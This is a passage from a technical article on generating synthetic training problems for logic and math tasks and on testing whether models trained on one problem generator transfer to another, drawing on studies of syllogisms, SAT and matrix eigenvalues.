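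Other work has tried to prove that a backward generator is general enough. Kera, Ishihara and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases*, trained transformers to convert systems of polynomial equations into a standard form, a *Gröbner basis*, that makes them easier to solve. Computing a Gröbner basis can be extremely slow, so they drew the bases at random and looked for ways to scramble each into an ordinary-looking system with the same solutions. This was orders of magnitude faster than a naive forward approach. Malhou, Perret and Lauter (2025), in *HATSolver*, extended the method from five variables to 13, using a network designed for long systems of equations.

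Kambe, Maeda and Vaccon (2025), in *Geometric Generality of Transformer-Based Gröbner Basis Computation*, studied which systems the scrambling can produce. Under an unproved assumption, they showed that, for a fixed number of equations, its possible outputs are *Zariski dense* among all systems with the same basis. Roughly, any polynomial equation in the coefficients that holds for every output also holds for all those systems, so the generator is not confined to a special family defined by such equations.

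Malhou and colleagues cite this proof as ensuring "a rich and diverse training set", but it proves less than that. A dense set can still leave out individual systems, and the proof does not address how often the generator produces each kind of system. The theorem also requires a number system such as the rational numbers, so it does not apply to Malhou and colleagues' arithmetic, which uses only seven numbers.

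When problems are in ordinary language, deriving them from solutions no longer guarantees they are correct. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that starts from a correct solution and writes a new problem description to match its code. The description can be wrong or incomplete, so the method solves each new problem and keeps it only if the outputs match. *ReverseMath* (2026) inverts school arithmetic problems so that a model has to reason back from the answer. Training with inverted problems beat training with repeated copies of the originals in 17 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains appeared especially on harder benchmarks, so inverted problems may teach something the originals don't.

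### A limit on fast generators

In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove that for some tasks with yes-or-no answers, no polynomial-time generator of correctly labeled problems can cover the whole problem space. A generator runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

The theorem depends on two classes of problems. In NP, every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. SAT belongs to NP because a satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable. In coNP, every "no" answer has such a proof. Yehuda and colleagues assume that NP and coNP are different, as computer scientists generally believe. This implies that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof that they are unsatisfiable.

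A random generator makes its choices by drawing random bits. Suppose a fast generator outputs a formula labelled "unsatisfiable", and someone records the bits it drew. Anyone can then rerun the generator with those bits and confirm that it produces the same formula and label. The recorded bits are therefore a short, quickly checkable proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If a fast generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, all of them would have such proofs, and NP would equal coNP.

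For SAT, the difficulty arises only with unsatisfiable formulas. A generator can produce any satisfiable formula by first choosing an assignment and then drawing clauses that the assignment satisfies.

The same argument shows that the problems a fast generator does produce form an easier task. Their "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs, so the task is in both NP and coNP. If NP and coNP differ, no such task can be *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yehuda and colleagues prove this for every NP-hard problem and every fast labelled generator, including those that rewrite a few solved examples.

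The theorem does not apply to a generator that runs a complete solver on random formulas, because the solver may take exponential time. If the generator discards every formula that the solver cannot finish within a polynomial time limit, it runs in polynomial time and the theorem applies again.

Yehuda and colleagues illustrate the danger with the NP-complete task of deciding whether one database query's results always include another's. They used a theorem prover to label a small set of query pairs, then made 99 variants of each through changes that preserve the label. A neural network reached 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. Its accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537 million pairs of small queries, where always answering "no" would have scored above 90%, and lower still on a balanced set of large queries. The network clearly failed to transfer, but rewriting a few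 examples can bias a dataset for reasons unrelated to the theorem, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

The theorem does not limit what a neural network can learn from suitable data, as Yehuda and colleagues point out. It also doesn't show that the missing problems are numerous or that the remaining ones are easy in practice. Factoring large numbers, for example, lies in both NP and coNP when posed as a yes-or-no question, but nobody knows a fast method for it on ordinary computers. Yehuda and colleagues construct an NP-hard problem for which the first bit of an input from any fast generator reveals the label, with high probability for long inputs. But they designed this problem for the purpose, and they only conjecture that many other problems show a milder form of this effect.

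The theorem also does not explain the failures on simpler logic tasks. A program can solve any SimpleLogic puzzle quickly by applying the rules until nothing new follows. A fast generator can therefore produce and label every puzzle, and its remaining bias comes from how often it produces each kind.

### Matrices with chosen eigenvalues

In *What is my math transformer doing?*, Charton (2022) suggests that experiments with matrices might be a counterexample to the claim that the generator limits the model. The main task was to compute the *eigenvalues* of a symmetric matrix, the factors by which it stretches or flips space along certain perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues of a matrix filled with independent random numbers follow a semicircle-shaped distribution. To get other distributions, Charton split a random matrix into its eigenvalues and directions, replaced the eigenvalues with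 newly drawn ones, and reassembled the matrix. This is backward generation, since the eigenvalues are the answer.

The table shows accuracy on 5×5 matrices. The uniform distribution spreads eigenvalues evenly over a range, while the Laplace distribution concentrates them near zero but occasionally produces very large ones. In the "positive" versions, Charton removed the eigenvalues' minus signs.

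| Training eigenvalues | Semicircle test | Laplace test | Positive semicircle test | Positive Laplace test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicircle | 100% | 39% | 1% | 5% |
| Uniform | 93% | 70% | 92% | 70% |
| Laplace | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Positive semicircle | 0% | 4% | 100% | 78% |
| Positive Laplace | 0% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Models trained on matrices with independent random entries (semicircle matrices), the most obvious kind to generate, transferred worst to the other mixed-sign distributions. On larger, 8×8 matrices, after 36 million examples, a model trained on semicircle matrices had learned almost nothing, while one trained on Laplace matrices scored 100% on the semicircle test.

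Charton also notes that only 0.4% of Laplace matrices of this size have all positive eigenvalues, yet the Laplace model scored 100% on two of the three positive test sets and 97% on the third. Charton argues that this result rules out interpolation between memorised examples, and that a model trained on solvable problems might therefore solve hard ones.

This experiment is a weaker reply to Yehuda and colleagues than it looks. Fast algorithms exist for approximating eigenvalues, so their theorem doesn't apply to the task. The training data also included 144,000 positive matrices (0.4% of 36 million), hundreds of times more than the 300 examples that transformed the Lyapunov results. The experiment shows that a model can master a kind of problem that is rare in its training data. Transfer failed when the data left a kind out entirely. Models trained only on positive eigenvalues scored between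 0% and 5% on the mixed-sign tests, roughly the share of test matrices whose eigenvalues happened to be all positive.

It remains unclear why the Laplace distribution works so well. Charton used matrix inversion to test whether it helps by supplying more extreme cases. A matrix is difficult to invert when its largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, is many times its smallest. Drawing eigenvalues uniformly produces the fewest such matrices, but a model trained on matrices with uniform eigenvalues transferred about as well as one trained on matrices with Laplace-distributed eigenvalues.

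## Testing a model across generators

The integration and eigenvalue results came from the same kind of experiment, in which each generator supplies both a training set and a test set. The procedure works for any task that a program can generate:

1. Write two or more generators for one problem space, and label all their problems by the same rules.
2. Train a fresh copy of the model on each generator's output, with the same number of problems and the same settings.
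3. Test every copy on new problems from every generator.
4. Put the scores in a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test set.

A cell holds in-distribution accuracy if the training and test generators match. Otherwise, it holds *cross-generator accuracy*, the accuracy on problems from a generator that the model did not train on. For each test generator (one column), the *transfer gap* is the accuracy of the model trained on that generator minus the accuracy of a model trained on another.

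Comparing a model's scores along a row can mislead, because one test may be harder. Suppose a model scores 95% on problems from the generator it was trained on and 75% on problems from another. If the model trained on that other generator also scores 75% on its problems, the transfer gap is zero.

Each column also needs a chance level, the score for always giving the more common answer. If the model trained on the test's own generator barely beats chance, the column is little use for measuring transfer, since the problems may be too hard for any of the models. A large gap can also have causes other than faulty reasoning, such as a difference in problem length.

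### Random syllogisms

Schlegel and colleagues ran this experiment on the *extended syllogistic*, which adds negated subjects to Aristotle's four sentence forms, as in "Every non-artist is a beekeeper". Their random generator writes each sentence in three steps:

1. Make the sentence universal ("Every" or "No") with probability 0.8, and otherwise a "Some" sentence.
2. Negate the subject with probability 0.5, and separately negate the other noun with probability 0.5.
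3. Pick the two nouns at random from a list.

The generator discards sentences that contradict themselves, such as "Some artist is not an artist". Problems have between 15 and 30 sentences, with equal numbers of problems at each size. Each problem draws on 0.8 nouns per sentence, so a problem with 20 sentences draws on 16 nouns. Schlegel and colleagues found by trial that this ratio makes about half of the problems satisfiable. Vampire, the theorem prover that labels the problems, also records the length of each proof of contradiction and the number of sentences the proof uses. The training and test problems use different nouns, so a model cannot succeed by memorising facts about particular nouns.

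The code repository, *NLR* by schlevik, exposes these probabilities as parameters and has separate scripts for random and constructed problems.

### Building a contradiction from a path

The constructed generator treats a set of sentences as a graph. Each noun has two points, such as "artist" and "non-artist". The sentence "Every artist is a beekeeper" adds an arrow from "artist" to "beekeeper" and another from "non-beekeeper" to "non-artist", because anyone who is not a beekeeper cannot be an artist. "No carpenter is a dentist" adds arrows from "carpenter" to "non-dentist" and from "dentist" to "non-carpenter". Following the arrows means drawing one conclusion after another.

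"Some" sentences add no arrows. Each one asserts that somebody belongs to two points at once. Call these points ℓ and m, write a bar for the opposite point, and write ⇒ for a path of one or more arrows. Pratt-Hartmann and Moss (2008), in *Logics for the Relational Syllogistic*, supply the logic behind the following test. A set of sentences is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains a *forbidden configuration*, which takes one of these forms:

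- For some "Some" sentence, ℓ ⇒ m̄. Whoever is ℓ cannot be m, but the sentence says that somebody is both.
- For some "Some" sentence, ℓ ⇒ ℓ̄ or m ⇒ m̄. Nobody can belong to that point at all.
- For some noun o, both o ⇒ ō and ō ⇒ o. Nobody can be an o, and nobody can fail to be one.

The last form needs no "Some" sentence, because the logic assumes that at least one thing exists. It arises only in the extended fragment.

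To build an unsatisfiable problem, the generator writes a forbidden path of a chosen length and adds random sentences that do not create a shorter one. For a satisfiable problem, it reverses one arrow in the path and checks that the other sentences cause no contradiction.

A small problem with a path of length three might begin with these sentences:

> Every artist is a beekeeper. Every beekeeper is a carpenter. No carpenter is a dentist. Some artist is a dentist.

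The path runs from "artist" through "beekeeper" and "carpenter" to "non-dentist", which contradicts the last sentence. Now add three others:

> Every electrician is a beekeeper. Every dentist is a farmer. Some farmer is not an electrician.

None of these creates a shorter path from "artist" to "non-dentist", so the generator can keep them. It would have to reject "Every artist is a carpenter", which shortens the path to two arrows, and "No artist is a dentist", which directly contradicts the "Some" sentence. The shuffled problem has seven sentences, four of which produce the contradiction.

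Its satisfiable twin replaces "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" with "Every carpenter is a beekeeper". The path from "artist" now stops at "beekeeper". All seven sentences are true in a world with a single inhabitant who is an artist, beekeeper, dentist and farmer, but not a carpenter or electrician. The twins contain the same words the same number of times, so a model cannot tell them apart by counting words.

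Swapping the two nouns in a sentence does not always reverse its arrow. "No dentist is a carpenter" means the same as "No carpenter is a dentist", so that swap would leave the contradiction in place. The reversed arrow runs from "non-dentist" to "carpenter", or in English, "Every non-dentist is a carpenter".

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), each problem offers several candidate conclusions, and a more recent generator creates the near-misses by first building a proof for every conclusion. It leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the others by deleting a premise or by adding or removing a negation. Deletion leaves the wrong conclusions with fewer premises, which a model might use as a cue. Reversing an arrow avoids this problem because it doesn't change the number of premises.

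### The scores

Schlegel and colleagues trained three transformers, RoBERTa, Electra and XLNet. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on the extended syllogistic:

| Training data | Random test | Constructed test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 86% | 68% |
| Constructed, path lengths 2 to 6 | 54% | 96% |

On the random test, the transfer gap is 32 points. The more common answer makes up 54% of that test, so the model trained on constructed problems did no better than always giving that answer. On the constructed test, the gap is about 28 points, but the two scores in that column come from slightly different tests. The 96% is for paths of up to ten arrows, longer than any in training, and the 68% is for paths of two to six.

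After training on random problems, the three transformers averaged 76% on random problems and 65% on constructed ones. XLNet lowered the averages, scoring only 61% on random problems. There is no such average for constructed training because only RoBERTa converged on constructed problems. Comparing RoBERTa's 54% on random problems after constructed training with the 76% average would give a gap of 22 points, which understates RoBERTa's own loss.

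The result therefore comes from one pretrained model, and Schlegel and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset. With other settings, Electra and XLNet might have learned the constructed problems too, and might have transferred better or worse. Sampling error is a smaller concern. They estimated the margin of error on their scores at no more than about two points, and training on data from different random seeds shifted accuracy by up to two points.

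The model trained on random problems had not mastered the task either. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86% to 62% when the random problems grew from 15–30 sentences to 30–40. The longer problems required arguments of about the same length, with the average contradiction using 3.5 sentences in the original problems and 3.6 in those with 30 to 45.

These were small models by current standards, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) trained two other transformers, T5 and DeBERTa, on twice as many random problems from the critical region of the same fragment. The models scored 88% and 89%, only slightly above RoBERTa. T5 fell to 75% on problems with somewhat more nouns than in training, and to 71% on problems with more still. Madusanka and colleagues caution that some of their problems may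 be trivial despite coming from the critical region. They did not test on constructed problems, so their results do not show whether these models would have had a smaller transfer gap.

Among constructed problems, RoBERTa trained on random data did best on those with paths of two arrows and did not generalise to longer paths. This may be because its training data contained few longer paths. In a random problem with 16 universal and four "Some" sentences, contradictory paths of two arrows are about eight times as common as those of six, because each extra arrow requires another sentence that happens to fit.

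Schlegel and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on random data after removing the unsatisfiable problems with short proofs. This model did best on paths of five arrows and worse on both shorter and longer ones, so filtering shifted the range of lengths it handled well without widening it. Its overall accuracy on constructed problems was 58%, ten percentage points lower than after ordinary random training.

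### Adding verbs

The *relational syllogistic* adds transitive verbs to the ordinary syllogistic, as in "Every artist chases some beekeeper". It has about half a dozen kinds of forbidden configuration, and the constructed generator used only the most complex. Its smallest version has six sentences, four of which might be:

> Every artist is a beekeeper. Every artist is a carpenter. Every dentist admires every beekeeper. No dentist admires any carpenter.

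The other two sentences guarantee that at least one artist and one dentist exist. The artist is both a beekeeper and a carpenter, so the dentist must both admire and not admire the artist. Replacing each sentence with a chain of sentences means the contradiction takes more steps to derive.

RoBERTa's scores differ even more than on the extended syllogistic:

| Training data | Random test | Constructed test |
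|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 57% |
| Constructed | 48% | 100% |

All three transformers learned the constructed problems this time, but each scored 48% on random ones, below the 52% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Schlegel and colleagues expected this failure because the only contradictions in the constructed training set followed the six-part pattern. They estimated that 90% of the unsatisfiable random problems contain a contradiction among the sentences without verbs, a kind the models had never seen in training.

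They then trained RoBERTa on constructed problems from both fragments, and it scored 88% on random relational problems, only seven points below the model trained on random relational problems. Constructed training can therefore transfer to random data. This is hard to reconcile with the 54% on random syllogisms, because the constructed syllogisms were the part of the mixture that contained contradictions without verbs. One possible reason is that the relational fragment has no negated subjects, which may make its contradictions easier to spot. Schlegel and colleagues do not report the mixed model's score on random syllogisms, which would help to settle this.

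Transfer between the random datasets was also uneven. RoBERTa scored 79% on random relational problems after training on random syllogisms, but only 61% on random syllogisms after training on relational problems. About 80% of the sentences in a relational problem are ordinary syllogistic sentences, so the second score should have been higher if the model had learned to find contradictions among them. The relational problems lack negated subjects, but this cannot fully explain the low score. Training on a larger relational fragment that includes them raised the score on random syllogisms only to 70%, compared with 86% after training on syllogisms.

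### Short proofs and long proofs

A single random generator can also supply several datasets if the builder sorts its problems by difficulty. Schlegel and colleagues sorted unsatisfiable problems by the number of lines in Vampire's proof, which is a rough measure because Vampire does not always find the shortest proof. One training set contained proofs of at least six lines, most of them fairly short, and the other contained only proofs of at least 22 lines. Both included an equal number of random satisfiable problems. RoBERTa's scores on the extended syllogistic were:

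| Proofs in training | Satisfiable problems | Proofs of at most 12 lines | Proofs of at least 42 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 6 lines | 78% | 99% | 71% |
| At least 22 lines | 60% | 64% | 100% |

Training on long proofs raised accuracy on even longer ones to 100% but lowered accuracy on short ones by 35 points. In the fragment with relative clauses ("Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter"), the three transformers trained on long proofs recognised 33% of the short contradictions on average, compared with 99% after training on the easier set.

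All the problems in a column of this table have the same correct answer, so a model could score 100% on long proofs by calling everything unsatisfiable, but it would then score 0% on the satisfiable column. On an even mixture of satisfiable problems and long proofs, the model trained on long proofs would score 80% and the other model 74.5%. With short proofs in the mixture instead, the scores would be 62% and 88.5%. Training on long proofs therefore gained 5.5 points on the harder mixture and lost 26.5 on the easier one.

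Other experiments give conflicting results on whether training on hard problems harms performance on easy ones. Richardson and Sabharwal's models did better on easy recipe problems after training near the critical ratio. In *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on random 3-SAT formulas with a clause ratio of about 4.7. It scored 95.5% at that ratio and higher at ratios where formulas are easier for solvers, with 97.6% at 3.5 and 99.4% at 6. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models trained by reinforcement learning on one of five difficulty levels. Those trained on the two hardest levels could also solve simple problems, while those trained on easier levels failed on harder ones. By contrast, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), which sorts problems into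 ten levels, reports the best results when training and test difficulty are similar and only limited transfer from hard to easy.

These studies use different measures of difficulty, which may explain some of the disagreement. Training sets near the critical ratio still include some easy formulas, whereas Schlegel and colleagues' filter removed every contradiction with a short proof. Their model therefore never saw the kind of unsatisfiable problem it later failed to recognise.

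### Did the constructed data contain every pattern?

Schlegel and colleagues find the failure on random syllogisms more puzzling than the relational one because, they write, the constructed data covered all possible patterns of contradiction. The data may have covered every form that a forbidden configuration can take, but it did not cover every path length. The training problems had paths of two to six arrows, and the generator rejected additions that created shorter ones. "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some artist is not a beekeeper" contradict each other through a single arrow, so this pair could not appear in the constructed training set.

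Random problems often contain such pairs. Take a problem with 16 nouns, 16 universal sentences and four "Some" sentences. The nouns form 120 pairs, and each pair allows four universal statements with different meanings, which makes 480 in all. Each "Some" sentence directly contradicts exactly one of them. There are 16 × 4 = 64 ways to match a universal sentence with a "Some" sentence, so the probability of at least one direct contradiction is about

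$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{480}\right)^{64}\approx 0.125$$

About one in eight random problems therefore contains a kind of contradiction that is absent from the constructed data. Roughly half of the random problems are unsatisfiable, so problems with this kind of contradiction make up about a quarter of the unsatisfiable ones.

The omission explains less than half of the transfer gap. Even if the model trained on constructed problems got every one-arrow problem wrong and the model trained on random problems got them all right, these problems would account for only about 12.5 of the 32 points. Besides, a model that had learned to follow paths of two to ten arrows should have no difficulty with a path of one.

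The datasets differ in other ways that might matter more. An unsatisfiable random problem can contain several contradictions, and finding any one of them is enough. A constructed problem has one planted contradiction, and any accidental ones must be at least as long. The mix of contradiction forms may also differ. In one form, two universal sentences directly rule out a noun that a "Some" sentence is about ("Every artist is a beekeeper", "No artist is a beekeeper", "Some artist is a carpenter"). This form is about as common as a direct contradiction in random problems of this size, but Schlegel and colleagues do not say how often it appears in their constructed data.

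The two sets differ most clearly in their satisfiable problems. Every satisfiable problem in the constructed set contains a path with one arrow reversed, while a random satisfiable problem may contain nothing like a broken path. Training on constructed problems rewards a model for telling an intact path from a broken one, but doesn't teach it what to answer when a problem contains neither.

Separate scores for satisfiable and unsatisfiable random problems would help test this explanation, because an overall score of 54% could mean that the model nearly always gave the same answer or that it made many mistakes of both kinds. Another test would use intermediate generators that each change one property of the constructed data. One could allow direct contradictions, another could plant two contradictions in each problem, and a third could replace the satisfiable twins with random satisfiable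 problems. If the model trained on the original constructed data failed on only one of these test sets, the property changed in that set would be the likely cause.

### Tables with more generators

A result from only two generators may depend heavily on which two the experimenter chose. *G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared seven SAT generators using *graph neural networks*, which take a formula as a graph of connected variables and clauses instead of as text. One of these networks, NeuroSAT, scored at least 96% on small problems from whichever generator it had trained on, but usually transferred poorly to the others.

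Networks trained on one generator, called SR, transferred better than the rest. SR produces pairs of formulas, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, that differ only in whether one variable is negated in one clause. These pairs resemble the twins in the constructed syllogism data, but the model trained on those twins did no better than chance on random problems, so such pairs alone are evidently not enough to ensure transfer. SR's formulas are otherwise random, with no planted contradiction of a chosen length, which may partly explain why networks trained on them transferred better.

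Even networks trained on SR did not transfer to every kind of problem. Fu, Tompkins and colleagues trained networks on subsets of SR problems and tested them on formulas from ten other sources. One network scored 95% on formulas designed to imitate some features of industrial problems and 93% on random 3-SAT, but only 54% on formulas about finding fully connected groups of points in a graph and 50% on formulas about a graph's symmetries. An experimenter who tested this network on only one source could have concluded that it transferred well or not at all, depending on the source.

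In another experiment, Fu, Tompkins and colleagues ran a solver on SR formulas and added the clauses it derived during its search. This kept the formulas' answers the same but lengthened the training formulas by about 16% on average. NeuroSAT, trained on the extended formulas, scored 99.9% on random 3-SAT formulas extended in the same way, but 50.0% on random 3-SAT formulas without the added clauses. Li and colleagues note that a solver needs only a few steps once such clauses are present, so the network may have learned to find the answer in the added clauses instead of working it out from the original ones.

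## Ruling out other causes of a low transfer score

A model may score near 50% on another generator's problems because it learned nothing that applies to them. A badly placed cut-off between the two answers, a difference in length or wording, a pattern missing from the training data, or one unlucky training run could also cause the low score. The easiest checks use only the saved problems and model outputs, so they come first.

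### Accuracy by answer, and ranking

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) tested whether BERT, a transformer closely related to RoBERTa, could tell if one sentence follows from another. For example, "They promised to lend Italy some land" implies that they promised to lend land to Italy, but not that they promised to lend Italy. BERT gave the same answer almost every time, so it was right on 99.9% of the pairs in which the second sentence follows and 2.3% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 50.8%, about what random guessing would also produce.

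Scoring each answer separately can also change which model looks better. Schlegel and colleagues found that XLNet, after training on random syllogisms with proofs of at least six lines, correctly identified 91% of the contradictions with long proofs, compared with 71% for RoBERTa. But XLNet was right on only 33% of satisfiable problems. On an even mixture of the two, it would score 62%, below RoBERTa's 74.5%.

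When a model favours one answer, it may still be able to tell the two kinds of problem apart. Subtracting the model's score for "satisfiable" from its score for "unsatisfiable" gives a margin, and its answer is "unsatisfiable" if the margin is above zero. A new generator can push all the margins up or down together. Here is an invented example with ten problems:

| Correct answer | Margins |
|---|---|
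| Satisfiable | 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.3 |
| Unsatisfiable | 1.4, 2.0, 2.6, 3.1, 3.5 |

All ten margins are above zero, so the model classifies every problem as unsatisfiable and scores 50%. But the unsatisfiable problems tend to have larger margins. The usual measure of this is the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unsatisfiable problem has a larger margin than a randomly chosen satisfiable one. The unsatisfiable problem has the larger margin in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 1.8 would raise accuracy to 80%.

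If the AUC is also near 0.5, moving the cut-off will not help much. An AUC well below 0.5 suggests that the model relies on a feature whose correlation with the answer is reversed in the new problems. A high AUC means that the model can still partly separate the answers, but not that it has learned the rule. If it had learned the rule exactly, the margins would stay on the correct side of zero under every generator. A displaced cut-off therefore suggests that something else, such as the number of sentences, affects the scores.

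*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) separates these effects for a fake-news detector tested on new topics. The detector's F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by about 18 points. Restoring the original mix of positive and negative cases brought F1 back to 94.3%, while choosing the best cut-off for the new topics brought it only to 88.9%. Average precision, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell by 5.2 points, which the paper counts as the genuine loss. This figure may overstate the loss, because average precision also tends to fall when positive cases become rarer, as they did here.

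AUC does not depend on the mix of answers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proves that AUC equals accuracy averaged over a range of mixes, but notes that it does not measure whether the model's probabilities are realistic. A model with a high AUC may be unusable until someone resets its cut-off, which requires labelled problems from the new generator. These should be separate from the test problems, or the corrected accuracy will look too good.

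### Length, vocabulary and format

Differences that have nothing to do with logic can lower a transfer score. RoBERTa did much worse on longer random syllogism problems, although the contradictions in them were hardly any longer. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) studied tests that add "and true is true" to a sentence. This does not change the sentence's meaning, but it lowers the accuracy of models trained on ordinary sentences.

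The best way to rule out other causes is to give both generators the same sentence templates, nouns, problem sizes and shuffling step. Some of these settings affect the answers. In the random syllogism generator, for example, the balance of answers depends on the ratio of nouns to sentences. The builder should therefore copy the random generator's problem sizes into the constructed generator, which can set the answer at any size.

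If the datasets already exist, the experimenter can compare scores on problems of equal length. The experimenter can also rewrite the training generator's test problems in the other generator's format, without changing their answers. If accuracy falls by about as much as it did on the other generator, format can explain the low score, but if accuracy stays the same, the low score has some other cause.

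Unfamiliar vocabulary is unlikely to have caused the model's failure on the random syllogism test, because the model did well on the constructed test, where the nouns were just as unfamiliar.

If the gap disappears when the datasets are matched for length and punctuation, the model has still failed to transfer, since the rules of logic do not depend on either. But the failure should not be attributed to the patterns of reasoning.

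### Auditing coverage

A coverage audit counts how often each pattern appears at each depth in the training and test sets. The table shows part of an audit for the syllogisms, covering contradictions in which a path joins the two points of a "Some" sentence. The random column assumes problems with 16 nouns, 16 universal sentences and four "Some" sentences. The constructed column assumes that the generator uses its five path lengths equally often.

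| Arrows in the path | Random | Constructed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0% |
| 2 | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 13% | 20% |
| 5 | 7% | 20% |
| 6 | 3% | 20% |
| 7 or more | 2% | 0% |

The random column comes from the expected number of contradictory paths with k arrows in one problem, counting paths that visit each noun at most once:

$$E_k=4\cdot\frac{16\cdot15\cdots(17-k)}{480^k}\cdot 28\cdot26\cdots(32-2k)$$

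The 4 stands for the "Some" sentences. The fraction is the expected number of ways to find the k required statements among the 16 universal sentences, given 480 possible statements. The remaining product is the number of possible intermediate points, and equals 1 when k = 1.

If a pattern is common in the test set but missing from training, the experimenter should remove the test problems that depend on it and score the rest. If the score recovers, the missing data is the likely cause. Otherwise, the low score needs another explanation. On syllogisms, for example, the one-arrow contradictions missing from training explain less than half of the transfer gap.

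The number of examples matters as well as the percentage. In 60,000 random problems of this size, the formula predicts about 870 six-arrow paths but about four with ten arrows. The random generator produces both lengths, but a model can hardly learn much from four examples.

Separate histograms for pattern and depth can miss a gap, because a training set may include every pattern and every depth but never a particular pattern at a particular depth. The audit should therefore count combinations of pattern and depth. It should also cover satisfiable problems, for example by counting how many contain a nearly complete path.

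An audit of one task may not apply to a similar one. Schlegel and colleagues report that the "overwhelming majority" of contradictions in their random data have proofs of at most 12 lines, but the share ranges from 86% in one fragment to 29% in another.

### Repeating the training run

Training depends on random choices, such as the initial values of new parameters and the order of the examples. A number called the *seed* determines these choices, so changing it gives another run of the same procedure. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, used 100 seeds to *fine-tune* BERT, which means continuing to train an already trained model on new examples. The examples came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that people had labelled. McCoy and colleagues then tested each copy on HANS, a set of generated pairs designed to expose shortcuts such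 as judging by shared words:

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" does not imply "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

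Someone who had trained a single copy could have reported almost any score from 0% to 66% for the swapped sentences, but every copy failed on the passive sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes evidence that the more successful copies had learned to use sentence structure, while the others had learned to treat a sentence roughly as a bag of words.

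D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with similar in-distribution accuracy. These models may behave very differently on other data. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with five separately pretrained versions and fine-tuned each one 20 times. Accuracy on MNLI again stayed within about one point. Its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07, so choosing the best run on MNLI would not have helped find the best run on HANS. The pretraining seed also made a difference, which experimenters cannot see if they always start from the same public model.

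Underspecification differs from cases in which the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use a misleading cue. Such cases cannot arise when a program labels logic problems correctly, because the true rule scores 100% on problems from every generator. The training data always allow the right solution, but they may allow others too. Every run may still end up with the same wrong solution if training strongly favours it.

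If some runs transfer and others don't, the network can learn a solution that transfers from these data, but the training procedure does not reliably produce it. If all of them fail, there may have been too few runs to see a success. If each run has a 10% chance of transferring, ten runs have a 35% chance of all failing, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

It helps to report every run, because an average can hide a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on a counting task were nearly perfect on sequences of the lengths seen in training, whatever the random seed. On longer sequences, networks of the same design could split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

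Schlegel and colleagues trained five models on random relational problems generated from different seeds, and accuracy varied by up to two points. Accuracy on these problems therefore seems stable, but McCoy and colleagues' in-distribution scores were just as stable, and this stability doesn't show how much the 54% score on random syllogisms might change with another seed.

Some of the variation between runs comes from luck with a particular test set rather than real differences between models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates the two after fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each. Across runs, the smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited data of the same kind. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and an estimated 2.08 points, so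 most of its variation was real. An experimenter can check whether differences between runs are real by scoring the same runs on two separate test sets from one generator and seeing whether the same runs do best on both.

More recent studies have measured other sources of noise:

- *DERELAB* (2026) drew 20 test sets from one generator of reasoning problems. For five of eight language models, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 4% of the mean.
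- *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) instead changed the random seed used during evaluation. Across 20 runs, standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 points, and the problem was worst on tests with 30 and 40 questions. On a 30-question test, one answer is worth 3.3 points.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated training with only the seed changed and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that error bars usually show.

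Large generated test sets reduce the noise from sampling problems, but only repeated training shows how much the models themselves differ.

### Fine-tuning on a few target problems

Another check is to give the model a small number of problems from the generator on which it failed. Liu and colleagues call this *inoculation*. They fine-tune the trained model on these problems and then test it again on both the original and the new distribution. They interpret the results as follows:

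| New test | Original test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Stays high | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a weakness that a few examples cannot fix |
| Any result | Falls | The two datasets conflict, perhaps in their answer frequencies or cues |

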